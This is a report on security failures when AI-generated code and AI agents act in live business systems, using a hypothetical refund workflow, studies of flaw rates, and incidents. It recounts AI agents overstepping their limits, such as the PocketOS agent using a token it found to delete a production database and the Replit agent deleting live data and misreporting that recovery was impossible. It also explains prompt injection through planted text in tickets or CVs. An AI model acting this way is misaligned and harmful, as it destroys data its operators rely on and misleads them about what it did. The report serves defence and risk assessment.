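# When AI-Generated Code Can Act: Security Failures in Enterprise Workflows

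## What is an execution-level failure?

An execution-level failure is a failure of AI-generated code that results in a completed action in a live system. AI-generated code is code that an AI model wrote, wholly or partly, whether or not a person reviewed it afterwards. Companies now connect such code to the systems that run their business, where it pays invoices, grants approvals, changes customer records and calls other software. A mistake there can move money or alter a record before anyone has checked it. A wrong output, such as a bad draft or an incorrect figure, is less serious because someone can still discard it.

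"Execution-level failure" is a descriptive phrase, not a standard category. The closest official equivalent is the scope of the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers only systems whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which excludes ordinary chatbots. Software that pays a shop's customer the wrong refund has made such a change, whereas a chatbot that misquotes the refund policy has only produced a wrong output.

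Disclosure is a borderline case of execution-level failure. Reading a customer's file changes nothing, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, notes that nobody can reliably undo a leak. Once a program has sent the file to an outsider, it has completed an action, so the disclosure counts as an execution-level failure.

### One refund, step by step

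In a hypothetical example, a customer of an online shop receives a cracked $40 kettle and opens a support ticket asking for a refund. The shop's refund process has ordinary parts: a ticket, an agent, generated code, a credential and a payment system.

The ticket is untrusted input, meaning any data that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered. It is untrusted even if the customer is honest, because the shop did not write the text and cannot vouch for it. The photo she attaches and the tracking status that the courier's computers send back are untrusted for the same reason.

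The system that reads the ticket is an agent, meaning that an AI model chooses steps and carries them out by calling tools. NIST describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that supplies the tools. Older automation did not choose its own steps. IMD's *How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* distinguishes a workflow, which is a sequence of steps that people design up front, from an agent, which takes a high-level goal and decides for itself which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop. Companies combine the two, and the shop's refund process is a workflow in which an agent handles one step.

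The agent looks up the order, finds that a $40 kettle shipped last week, and concludes that the refund policy applies. But the model has received the shop's instructions and the customer's words together, as one run of text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model follows text in its input as if it were an instruction from its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the problem to how language models work. A model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. Whoever plants the text needs no access to the system. In the post's example, a job applicant hides a message to the model inside a CV, and the recruiter's software reads it with the rest of the CV, but a customer could also hide one in a refund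 ticket.

So far the agent has only produced text. To act, it makes a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as send an email or make a payment. In the shop, AI-generated code handles this step by taking the order number and amount from the agent and building a refund request in the format the payment system accepts.

That code may contain a vulnerability, which NIST's glossary defines as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. An important class here is code injection, a flaw that lets input data run as part of a program's commands. MITRE's *CWE-94*, the entry for it in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program that builds code partly from outside input and fails to neutralise the elements that would change what the code does. If the shop's code pasted the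 customer's order reference straight into a command, any commands in the reference could also run.

The best-known attack related to prompt injection is injection into database commands. Programs can reliably prevent it by keeping the command and the data separate, so that the database engine never interprets the data as an instruction. Prompt injection has no equally reliable fix, and David C thinks it may never have one.

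The shop can run the generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which code cannot reach live systems or data, so a botched request there harms no one. But issuing a refund eventually requires a request to the real payment system. Not every agent comes with a sandbox, either. OpenAI warns that the harness, the software layer that connects a model to its tools, does not by itself isolate anything.

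Outside, the request needs a credential, which is a key, password or token that identifies the program to the payment system. A program's authority is the set of actions that its credentials and permissions let it complete, and it can be far wider than anyone intended. The shop wanted a program that refunds broken kettles, but if the key works for any order of any size, the program has the authority to refund them all. OpenAI's guide makes the same distinction: a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions the organisation has authorised there.

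The payment system checks the key, finds the request well formed and sends $40 to the customer's card. It never receives the ticket, so it can't judge the reason for the refund. Before the money was sent, a check at any step could have kept a misreading or a wrong amount from causing a loss, but now the shop has to try to get its money back.

An attempt that a control blocks is therefore not an execution-level failure, even if the log entry looks alarming. OpenAI also wants incident teams to distinguish blocked attempts from execution-level failures, and suggests assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required.

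### Code from March and code from a second ago

The refund code in this story could have come into being at two quite different times.

A developer may have asked a model to write the refund code in March, run some tests and installed it. This is deployed generated code, meaning AI-generated code that is written in advance and then installed as part of a workflow. Every refund runs through the same code, so any flaw has been there since March, and a reviewer, test or scanning tool can find it before a customer encounters it. If none of them does, the flaw recurs with every ticket that meets its conditions until a single repair removes it for all of them.

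An agent may also run code it has just written. Suppose the customer paid half the price with a gift card, the installed function cannot split a refund, and the agent writes a short script that can. This is run-time generated code, meaning code or commands that an agent writes and runs while doing a task. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) contrasts traditional applications, which expose predefined functions, with agents that write and execute code in response to external input.

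No reviewer has read the gift-card script. The next such ticket may produce a different script, so a flaw may appear just once, and nobody will find it later unless the shop saved the script. The flaw can be caught by a control that works at the moment of execution, such as an automatic check, a sandbox or a limit in the payment system. Velida's *Preventing Unexpected Code Execution in AI Agents* reviews guidance on this from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes lists of software security risks), which recommends separating code generation from execution and putting a validation gate between them.

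The timing also lets a hostile ticket influence the run-time code itself, because the agent writes that code with the ticket already in its input. The developer finished the deployed code before the ticket existed, so the ticket can only give it data.

Many agents write no code at run time. Velida's agent, a side project that answers questions about personal health data, can call twelve fixed, read-only functions. The model still determines the values passed to each function, such as a date, and Velida has every function validate them before use.

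### Three explanations for one bank statement

If the refund goes wrong and the shop's bank statement shows $4,000 going out for a cracked $40 kettle, there are at least three possible explanations.

In one of them, the code is faulty. Payment systems often count in cents, and the generated function converts dollars to cents twice. The customer is honest, the agent asks for $40, and no attacker is involved.

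The code may also be sound and the input hostile. Someone has planted text in the ticket, the model follows it, and the agent asks for $4,000, which the code turns into a correctly formed request. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with the code unless they think it should have compared the amount with the order, in which case the distinction between faulty code and hostile input becomes less clear. David C uses an older term for the agent's role, "confused deputy", which means a component with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into using them.

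Or the agent made a mistake, even though the customer was honest and the code ran as written. The customer mentioned that her office had bought a hundred of these kettles, and the agent refunded all hundred.

OpenAI's guide gives a subtler hypothetical example of a mistaken decision. An agent that processes invoices finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. According to the guide, the agent may infer that renewing it supports its task and attempt the payment so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise the new commitment and escalate the question, while conventional software would stop because the case falls outside its rules.

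NIST divides the field in much the same way. In its request for evidence, it sets aside the flaws that agents share with all other software and concentrates on attacks through adversarial data and on uncompromised models that still behave harmfully. It also includes a cause missing from the kettle story, a backdoor deliberately placed in the model. To the shop, the effect of a backdoor could look just like a mistaken decision, even though an attacker caused it.

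*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, and that established security practice remains relevant but needs adapting. Catching the double conversion requires no adaptation, since a test with one known amount would expose it. The hundred kettles are harder to catch because every part of the request is valid and only the reading of the ticket is wrong.

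The causes also combine. Code injection by definition involves two of them, a flaw in the code and an input, usually malicious, that exploits it. Or suppose the agent mistakenly requests the same $40 refund twice. The customer gets $80 only if the model that wrote the code also left out a check for earlier refunds. With that check, the code would reject the second request with an error message.

An attacker could use a hostile ticket to set off the same pair on purpose, and how much the shop loses would then depend on what the key can do. The blast radius is the usual name for the harm still possible after all enforced controls have been applied. A key that works for any order increases the blast radius of each of these failures, though it causes none of them.

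To tell the causes apart afterwards, the shop needs records of the ticket, the agent's request, the code that ran and the payment system's response. The bank statement can't help because it shows $4,000 whatever the cause. OpenAI's minimum set of records is similar: who started the task, which agent acted, what tool action it took and where, which approvals applied, and what changed as a result. The list does not mention the text of code generated at run time, which an investigator would want first in the case of the gift-card script.

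### Where OWASP's categories fit

OWASP keeps one top-ten list for applications built on language models and another for agents. Three of the categories overlap with execution-level failure, but they describe weaknesses in a system rather than outcomes. A wrong refund is an execution-level failure, and a shop can have all three weaknesses for years without issuing one.

OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* concerns model output that reaches other components without enough validation. In one of its scenarios, a chat feature turns users' requests into database commands. A user asks it to delete every table, and the database does so because nothing checks the command first. In the kettle example, the equivalent failure is code that accepts the agent's figure of $4,000 without comparing it with the order.

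Excessive agency is about what the system can do once the output is wrong. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", so it covers both the planted text and the honest mistake. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. The shop would have too much functionality if its refund tool could also change a customer's bank details, and too many permissions if the key worked for every order. It would have too much autonomy if large refunds went out without an approval gate, a check that blocks an action until an authorised person approves it.

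Unexpected code execution is a category in the list of agent risks that OWASP (2025) published in December. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents generating or executing unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. Velida describes the category as focused on code that compromises the machine it runs on or escapes from its sandbox. The gift-card script runs normally but pays the wrong person, so it probably belongs under the neighbouring category of tool misuse, even though it seems to fit TechRepublic's summary.

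Many documents still cite improper output handling and excessive agency by their 2025 numbers, five and six. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August. Excessive agency has risen to third place, and improper output handling is last in the list given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. For this edition, OWASP weighed its community's ranking against thousands of real incidents. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, said that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency.

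The double conversion from dollars to cents would send the customer $4,000, but it does not fit neatly into any of the three. OWASP lists generated code with security holes as an example of improper output handling, but an arithmetic error in an installed function is an ordinary bug that programmers also make without models.

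## How often does AI-generated code contain security flaws?

Published rates range from about 3% of code changes to 44% of test tasks, and much of the difference comes from what researchers counted. Laboratory tests use tasks where a model could make a particular mistake, while surveys of public code include many files, changes or lines where that mistake wasn't possible.

In all of these studies, AI models wrote at least some of the code, no outside attacker took part, and the researchers counted flaws rather than harm. They looked for recognised kinds of security weakness, so their totals would probably not include the refund code's double conversion from dollars to cents.

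### Tasks that invite a flaw

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers four years of laboratory tests on more than 100 models. In the latest round, Veracode gave 11 new models 80 programming tasks and checked whether their code contained a known vulnerability. The average pass rate across all the models is 56%, so about 44% of tasks ended in vulnerable code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best among the new models at 68%, and six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%.

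The prompts gave no security guidance, so the figures show what a model writes when someone asks for a feature without mentioning security, which is probably how most office workers would ask. The data date from summer 2026, so they don't cover the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Veracode sells code security, including the kind of checking it recommends, so a high failure rate is good for its business. But an academic test on similar tasks found a roughly similar rate. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four Claude models 26 Python tasks from a public set that researchers built around known weaknesses, then checked the code with two scanners, programs that search code for risky patterns without running it. The scanners found nothing wrong in 54% of the first drafts from Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the four, and in 31% of those from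 Claude Haiku 4.5.

The 56% average combines very different results. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection, which targets databases, but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, in which text that one person submits runs as code in another person's browser. They passed 12% of the tasks on log injection, in which outside text forges or corrupts entries in a program's records. Veracode suggests that models learn some defences as repeatable patterns, while others depend on how data moves through the whole application. For example, a database query has a standard safe form, but whether a customer's name is safe to display depends on where it came from and which page will show it.

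Results also varied by programming language, with Java averaging just 30% even though it had improved more than any other language. Model size made little difference. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), a fact sheet on the same research, reports averages of 53% for large models and 51% for medium and small ones. All three are below the headline figure of 56%, so the company must have calculated that figure over a different set of models or weighted it differently. The rise from 55% in the first report is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Last year's top model scored 72%, four points above this year's.

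*Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) cites an early test of GitHub Copilot, one of the first coding assistants, in which about 40% of snippets contained a vulnerability. Tasks differ too much between studies to tell how much models have improved since then.

### Nine office scripts

In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write Python scripts for three jobs that an office worker without programming training might give a chatbot: collecting prices from a web page, sending templated emails to a list of recipients, and sorting incoming files into folders. They gave each chatbot the same prompts, ran each prompt once and did not change the code.

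Claude Code, a coding agent, then reviewed the nine scripts and reported 45 vulnerabilities. It merged duplicates, which left 17 classes of vulnerability. Of these, 14 appeared in code from at least two of the three tools, and nine appeared in code from all three.

The count of 45 issues can't measure how often flaws occur, because the review prompt told Claude Code to list no more than five issues per script and all nine scripts reached that limit. The true number could be higher. It could also be lower, since the model may have filled its lists with weak issues, and nobody confirmed the findings by hand or tried to exploit them. The 17 classes of issues range from serious vulnerabilities to unused code and a missing time limit on web requests.

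The limit also weakens Kahn and Hastings's conclusion that no tool was safer than the others, which rests partly on severity totals that differed by less than 10%. Each tool contributed three scripts with five findings each, so a tool with twice as many flaws as its rivals would still have had 15 on the list. The types of flaw are more informative than the totals. The three tools tended to leave out the same protections when given the same office job, so switching tools may not supply them.

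### Why a rate per file is lower

The rates are lower in code that people have kept. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files from GitHub with comments crediting an AI tool. The scanner CodeQL found at least one recognised weakness in 861 of the 7,117 files suitable for analysis, or 12.1%. Python had the highest rate, at 16% to 19% depending on the AI tool.

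These files date from February 2024 or earlier, and more than nine in ten were credited to ChatGPT, so the figure is out of date. The sample may also lean towards students and beginners, who have more reason to credit a chatbot in a comment. The figure is still useful beside Veracode's 44%, because both could be correct for the same model.

Suppose the kettle shop has a model write 100 files, and only 20 of them handle outside text in a way that could go wrong. If the model fails in 44% of those 20, about nine files contain a flaw, so the failure rate is 44% per risky task but about 9% per file. Longer files can raise the per-file rate because they may have more than one risky place. A file with three such places, each with an independent 44% chance of failure, has an 82% chance of containing at least one flaw (1 − 0.56³).

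Selection and detection add to the difference. Developers may have fixed or discarded the worst drafts before they reached GitHub. Scanners also miss flaws that depend on the program's purpose, whereas a test designer knows in advance which flaw to look for.

Veracode states in its fact sheet that AI writes roughly half of all committed code and that "the same 44% failure rate applies to half a codebase". The second claim would follow only if every piece of that code were a security task.

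The rate also depends on the unit measured. Developers usually submit work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review before it is added to the codebase. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the lines added in agents' pull requests for eight kinds of risky pattern and found at least one in 2.9% of the pull requests. The share was 9.5% for Claude Code, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for the other agents, and a longer change is more likely to contain a flaw.

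*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that 98.53% of "silent" pull requests from AI agents, those that drew no discussion, caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. That percentage can include requests that fix one vulnerability but introduce another. At this rate, a company that merges a thousand silent requests should expect about 15 to raise or lower its total number of vulnerabilities.

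### Is human code any safer?

Neither Veracode's test nor Schreiber and Tippe's survey includes human code for comparison. Early experiments that included human code had mixed results. According to Morkonda and colleagues, one found that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code, while another found no significant difference.

More recent comparisons are far larger, but they also disagree. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions from public repositories with versions that three models wrote from the functions' descriptions. In Python and Java, every model produced more functions with security findings than the human programmers did. In C, the human code had more high-severity findings, mostly buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it.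 But the human C functions were more than twice as long on average, and relative to length, only one of the three models had fewer high-severity findings than the humans.

The models in this comparison are old or fairly small. GPT-3.5, for instance, wrote OpenAI's share of the Python and Java. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from a set they had selected for its tendency to produce flaws, and its code still had security findings on about a third of them.

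Improta and colleagues compared raw model output with human code that was already part of a project. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, made a more even comparison. They found code with comments crediting an AI tool and matched it with code of similar size from the same repository, written before AI first appeared there. Kraishan likewise compared agents' pull requests with human ones from the same months and an overlapping set of repositories.

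Two other studies examined commits, which are saved sets of changes. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied real coding-agent sessions, separates "vibe-coded" commits, in which the agent wrote almost everything, from those that people wrote alone or with an agent. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) compared agent and human commits in 182 repositories over about a year. Agent commits introduced more security weaknesses and more outside packages with known vulnerabilities than human commits did, and agent code needed corrections at a 46% higher rate.

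| Study | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues | Python functions with a security finding | 5.7–8.0% | 5.6% |
| Improta and colleagues | Java functions with a security finding | 6.1–19.6% | 3.0% |
| Improta and colleagues | High-severity findings in C | 5,941–11,491 | 13,565 |
| Mao and colleagues | All scanner alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.04 | 13.56 |
| Mao and colleagues | High-risk alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.514 | 0.52 |
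| Kraishan | Pull requests with a risky pattern | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| *SWE-chat* | New findings per 1,000 lines, vibe-coded against human-only | 0.47 | 0.12 |

The results in favour of AI are weaker than they look. About half the alerts that Mao and colleagues counted concern unused or ineffective code, which is rarely dangerous, and the two groups do equally well on high-risk alerts. The advantage Kraishan found for agents comes largely from their leaving fewer passwords and keys in the code. When he measured patterns per line instead of per pull request, the differences from human code were negligible for all five agents.

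When studies find a higher rate of flaws in AI-generated code, the difference may reflect the task, because people choose which work to give an agent. A vibe-coded web application has more places for injection flaws than a human's edit to a settings file, and counting flaws per line doesn't remove that difference. Even the highest rate in *SWE-chat* is one new finding in about 2,100 lines.

AI-generated code is therefore not uniformly worse than human code, but there is better evidence that it is riskier when an agent writes it with little human involvement. In *SWE-chat*, commits that people and agents wrote together had 0.15 findings per 1,000 lines, close to the human figure and less than a third of the figure for vibe-coded commits. Xia and Miller also found that the maintenance burden of agents' code was about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a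 project merged without review. That burden includes all later changes, not just security fixes, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample to people, who also wrote most of the code. The study classified between 25% and 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the language, so the human share of vulnerabilities is not far from what we would expect if people and AI wrote equally secure code. The tool used to tell AI code from human code was right only 72% of the time, which is too unreliable to establish whether such a small difference is real.

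### Flaws that agents copy from nearby code

Human and AI flaws are also hard to separate because an agent reads the existing code before adding to it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reproduce existing flaws by giving them the same task in two versions of a codebase, which differed only in whether related code was secure.

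In each of the first experiment's 96 tasks, an agent built a new web application, either with no other applications present or alongside finished ones that the task did not require it to use. The researchers then tested whether the new application worked and ran real attacks against it in a test environment. Across three agents, the share of new applications that were both correct and secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications were insecure and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

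The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, the researchers removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to replace it. The tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the needed safeguard. Across five agents, the rate of secure code was on average 35.4 percentage points higher when the similar code contained the safeguard. GPT-5.6 Sol produced secure code in 91% of attempts with the safeguard present in similar code and in 42% without it.

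For business workflows, the 3.4-point figure is probably more relevant, since few companies write refund processes in C. But the agents in the first experiment could ignore the surrounding code, whereas an agent that extends an existing refund process has to read it. Sun and colleagues think this dependence on existing code explains why the second gap was so much larger. They also chose projects that contained a close match for the missing code, so the 35.4-point figure doesn't measure how often agents copy flaws in ordinary work.

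Telling agents to follow the project's existing style, a reasonable request to make of a new contributor, widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the agent. Warning them against copying bugs, or reminding them about security in general, narrowed the gap but did not close it. Unrelated flaws in the codebase had little effect, so agents repeat the specific omission that fits the task rather than writing less careful code overall.

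The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes. When the researchers asked three of them to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. They seldom warned users without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the concern in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, Claude Opus 5 did so for 5.9%, and the other three agents, including GPT-6 Astra, never did.

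A company's risk therefore depends on its existing code as well as the age of the model. If the shop's first refund function doesn't check who is requesting the refund, even a much better agent may leave that check out of the next one.

### The flaws that matter most in a workflow

A count of flaws doesn't show which ones are much more useful to an attacker, or more damaging after an honest mistake, when the code runs inside a business process.

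Injection lets outside text change a command or message that a program sends. In the office email scripts that Kahn and Hastings tested, someone who controlled an entry in the recipient list could alter a message or redirect it. Programs can guard against injection by keeping data separate from commands and rejecting values that don't fit the expected form. The good scores on SQL injection do not extend to every kind of injection. In Python, Improta and colleagues counted 13,419 cases of possible injection into operating-system commands in GPT-3.5's functions, compared with 2,243 in the human-written ones.

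A missing access check lets someone use a function or open a record without permission. A customer might read another customer's order, or a junior clerk might issue a refund that only a manager may approve. The fix is to check the user's identity and permissions on every request.

The low rates from public repositories are weak evidence about this class. A scanner can recognise a dangerous command, but it can't easily detect that code is missing a rule that exists only in the company's policy. When Morkonda and colleagues examined code for 12 classes of weakness, CodeQL's ready-made searches could not detect six of them, including missing authentication, so the researchers had to use a language model instead. Kraishan's eight patterns do not cover access checks. The flaw-copying study, however, tested authorisation in its web applications by attacking the finished programs.

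Path traversal lets a file name or folder setting direct a program outside its intended folder, where it can read or overwrite other files. A program can prevent this by working out the final location and refusing anything outside the permitted folder. All three file-sorting scripts used the destination folders in a settings file without this check. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) also found path traversal and injection among the common flaws in 675 security-related submissions by AI agents.

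Server-side request forgery lets an outsider reach systems that are closed to the public by giving a company's program a web address, which the program then fetches from inside the network. All three price-collecting scripts had this flaw, and Kahn and Hastings scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The usual fix is to allow requests only to listed destinations and block internal addresses.

Over-broad error handling catches every error in the same way, and may log it, but lets the program continue even when it should stop. Even without an attacker, the shop's refund code can pay the same customer twice if it fails to load the list of earlier refunds and treats the error as an empty list. This flaw appeared in the email scripts from all three tools, and Mao and colleagues found that error-handling problems made up a larger share of alerts in AI code than in human code. Programmers should handle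 the errors they expect and have the program stop on the rest.

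## Why does a flaw do more harm with live credentials and customer records?

The harm a flaw can do depends partly on which systems the code is connected to. Suppose a model writes an order page for the kettle shop but leaves out the access check, so anyone who enters an order number can see that order and claim a refund on it. The shop could run this page as a prototype in a sandbox or connect it to live systems.

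| | Sandboxed prototype | Live workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Invented orders | Real names, addresses and purchases |
| Credentials | A test key that can't move money | A key that the payment system accepts |
| Source of inputs | Examples that the developer types in | Customers, other software and strangers |
| Reversibility | The developer resets the database | The shop can ask for money back but can't undo a leak |
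| Number of users | One developer, perhaps a few colleagues | Every customer |
| Speed of detection | Seconds, if the developer opens the wrong order | Possibly months, because misuse looks like normal use |

The developer invented the orders in the prototype, so opening the wrong one reveals no real customer's details. On the live page, a customer who mistypes one digit of an order number may see a stranger's name and address, and someone who deliberately tries many numbers can collect thousands of customers' details.

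The refund button works in both versions, but the test key only simulates a refund, while the live key sends real money, even if the wrong customer pressed the button.

While testing, the developer enters order numbers that she expects to work. If she has created only one test customer, there are no other customers' orders to expose, so the missing check has no effect. Each real customer adds records that the page can reveal and is another person who might discover the flaw.

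Resetting the database undoes any mistake in the prototype, but it can't bring back the shop's money or make a stranger forget an address.

The shop may also take a long time to notice the flaw. A developer who opens the wrong order sees the mistake on her own screen. In the live shop, the same event only adds a log entry showing that a customer opened an order, one of hundreds that day. Six government security agencies describe a similar problem in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In their hypothetical example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the log shows only the actions of a trusted agent.

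None of these differences is in the page's code. The shop can turn the harmless version into the harmful one by replacing the test key with the live key and connecting the page to the real database.

### How authority grows unnoticed

A refund program that can delete customer accounts usually got that authority along with something else it needs, and rarely because the company decided it should have it.

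An agent that works under an employee's login has all of that employee's permissions. A senior engineer may have permission to delete whole systems but use it only twice a year. An agent running under her login has the same permission all day, even while correcting a spelling mistake.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. The Decoder adds, from the same report, that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions.

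Amazon disputes much of this, though neither account mentions an attacker. Amazon says the interruption was brief and affected only the service that shows customers their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It blames a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and The Stack quotes its explanation that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Even by Amazon's account, both the engineer and the agent had more authority than people realised.

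Sharing a service account can also give a program more authority than it needs. A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. The shop might create one for refunds and later let its stock program use it too, because the account already works and a new one would take a week to approve. The account now needs permission to change stock levels as well as issue refunds, so each program can do both. Both programs also appear under the same name in the log, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a problem.

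Credentials can also outlast the job they were for. If a token has no expiry date, anyone who finds a copy, perhaps in an old settings file, can use it years after its owner has finished with it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly.

A permission check can become outdated in the same way. In another of the agencies' examples, a company checks its customer-support agent's permissions only when the agent starts up. An attacker who takes over a third-party scheduling component can then use the agent's old approval to reach account-management functions, and from there the agents that handle billing and refunds.

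A token may be able to do much more than its name suggests. The name usually reflects why someone created the token, but the system that receives it checks only the token's permissions. A token that a developer thinks of as "the one for web addresses" may also be able to delete a database.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. An AI agent deleted its database, which was hosted by the cloud company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the company had recovered the data.

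On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), a coding agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. Crane says the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the task was routine. He says the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Abdelwahab confirms that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

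The agent needed a credential to delete anything on Railway. Abdelwahab reports that it found a long-lived token on the user's machine. Crane says the token was in a file unrelated to the task, and that he had created the token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services.

The token could do far more than that, because it gave access to everything in the account, the broadest level that Railway offers. Crane says that nothing warned him of this and that every Railway token was equally powerful. Abdelwahab says that Railway also had tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that it did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. None of these narrower tokens is limited to changing domains, but one for the staging environment alone should have kept the agent away from live data.

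The agent then sent Railway a single request to delete a volume that held the production database, the live one customers relied on. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent used the API, the interface through which programs send requests, and Railway carried out API deletions immediately.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

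The details of what happened to customers over the next day come from Crane. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, though the payment processor was still billing them. When Crane published his post, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

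On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says that PocketOS has all its data back. An agent could still make the same request, but Railway has since changed its API so that users can reverse any deletion for 48 hours, and it now also delays the deletion of backups.

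The deletion caused harm even though the data was recovered, and no attacker was involved. The agent issued the command at run time, so this was not a vulnerability in deployed generated code. The command itself was a valid request and had no bug. Scanning PocketOS's installed code for injection flaws or missing access checks would not have predicted the deletion, although a search for stored keys might have found the token.

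Crane's title refers to a statement the agent wrote when he asked for an explanation, which said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and listed the safety rules it had broken. The guess is plausible, but the statement is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it is true. The statement is better evidence that the rules were in the agent's instructions, and Crane says they match his project's rules and Cursor's documentation. Those rules were only text for the model to follow, and nothing in Railway's API enforced them.

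### Replit and later deletions

Nine months earlier, an agent on Replit, a platform for building and hosting software, had deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, during a 12-day coding experiment. In a post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database". Replit began separating development from production automatically only after the deletion. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, but its agent reached production using a token it had found.

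Again, no attacker took part, the agent acted at run time, and the owner recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually after the agent told him that restoring an earlier version would not work. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit also improved its recovery system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change live code.

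Users reported more deletions in July 2026, this time with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer Bruno Lemos said that the model had damaged a live database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes his screenshot of the model's output, according to which the model had run destructive tests by mistake and emptied the database's tables. Such tests are normal on a throwaway copy, where developers often clear the data before each run. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

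OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux (quoted in Willison, 2026) investigated a handful of cases in which the model had deleted users' files. Most often, the user had switched on full access and was running the agent without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. In a sandbox, the same mistake should not have destroyed anything of value.

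### Applications that left their databases open

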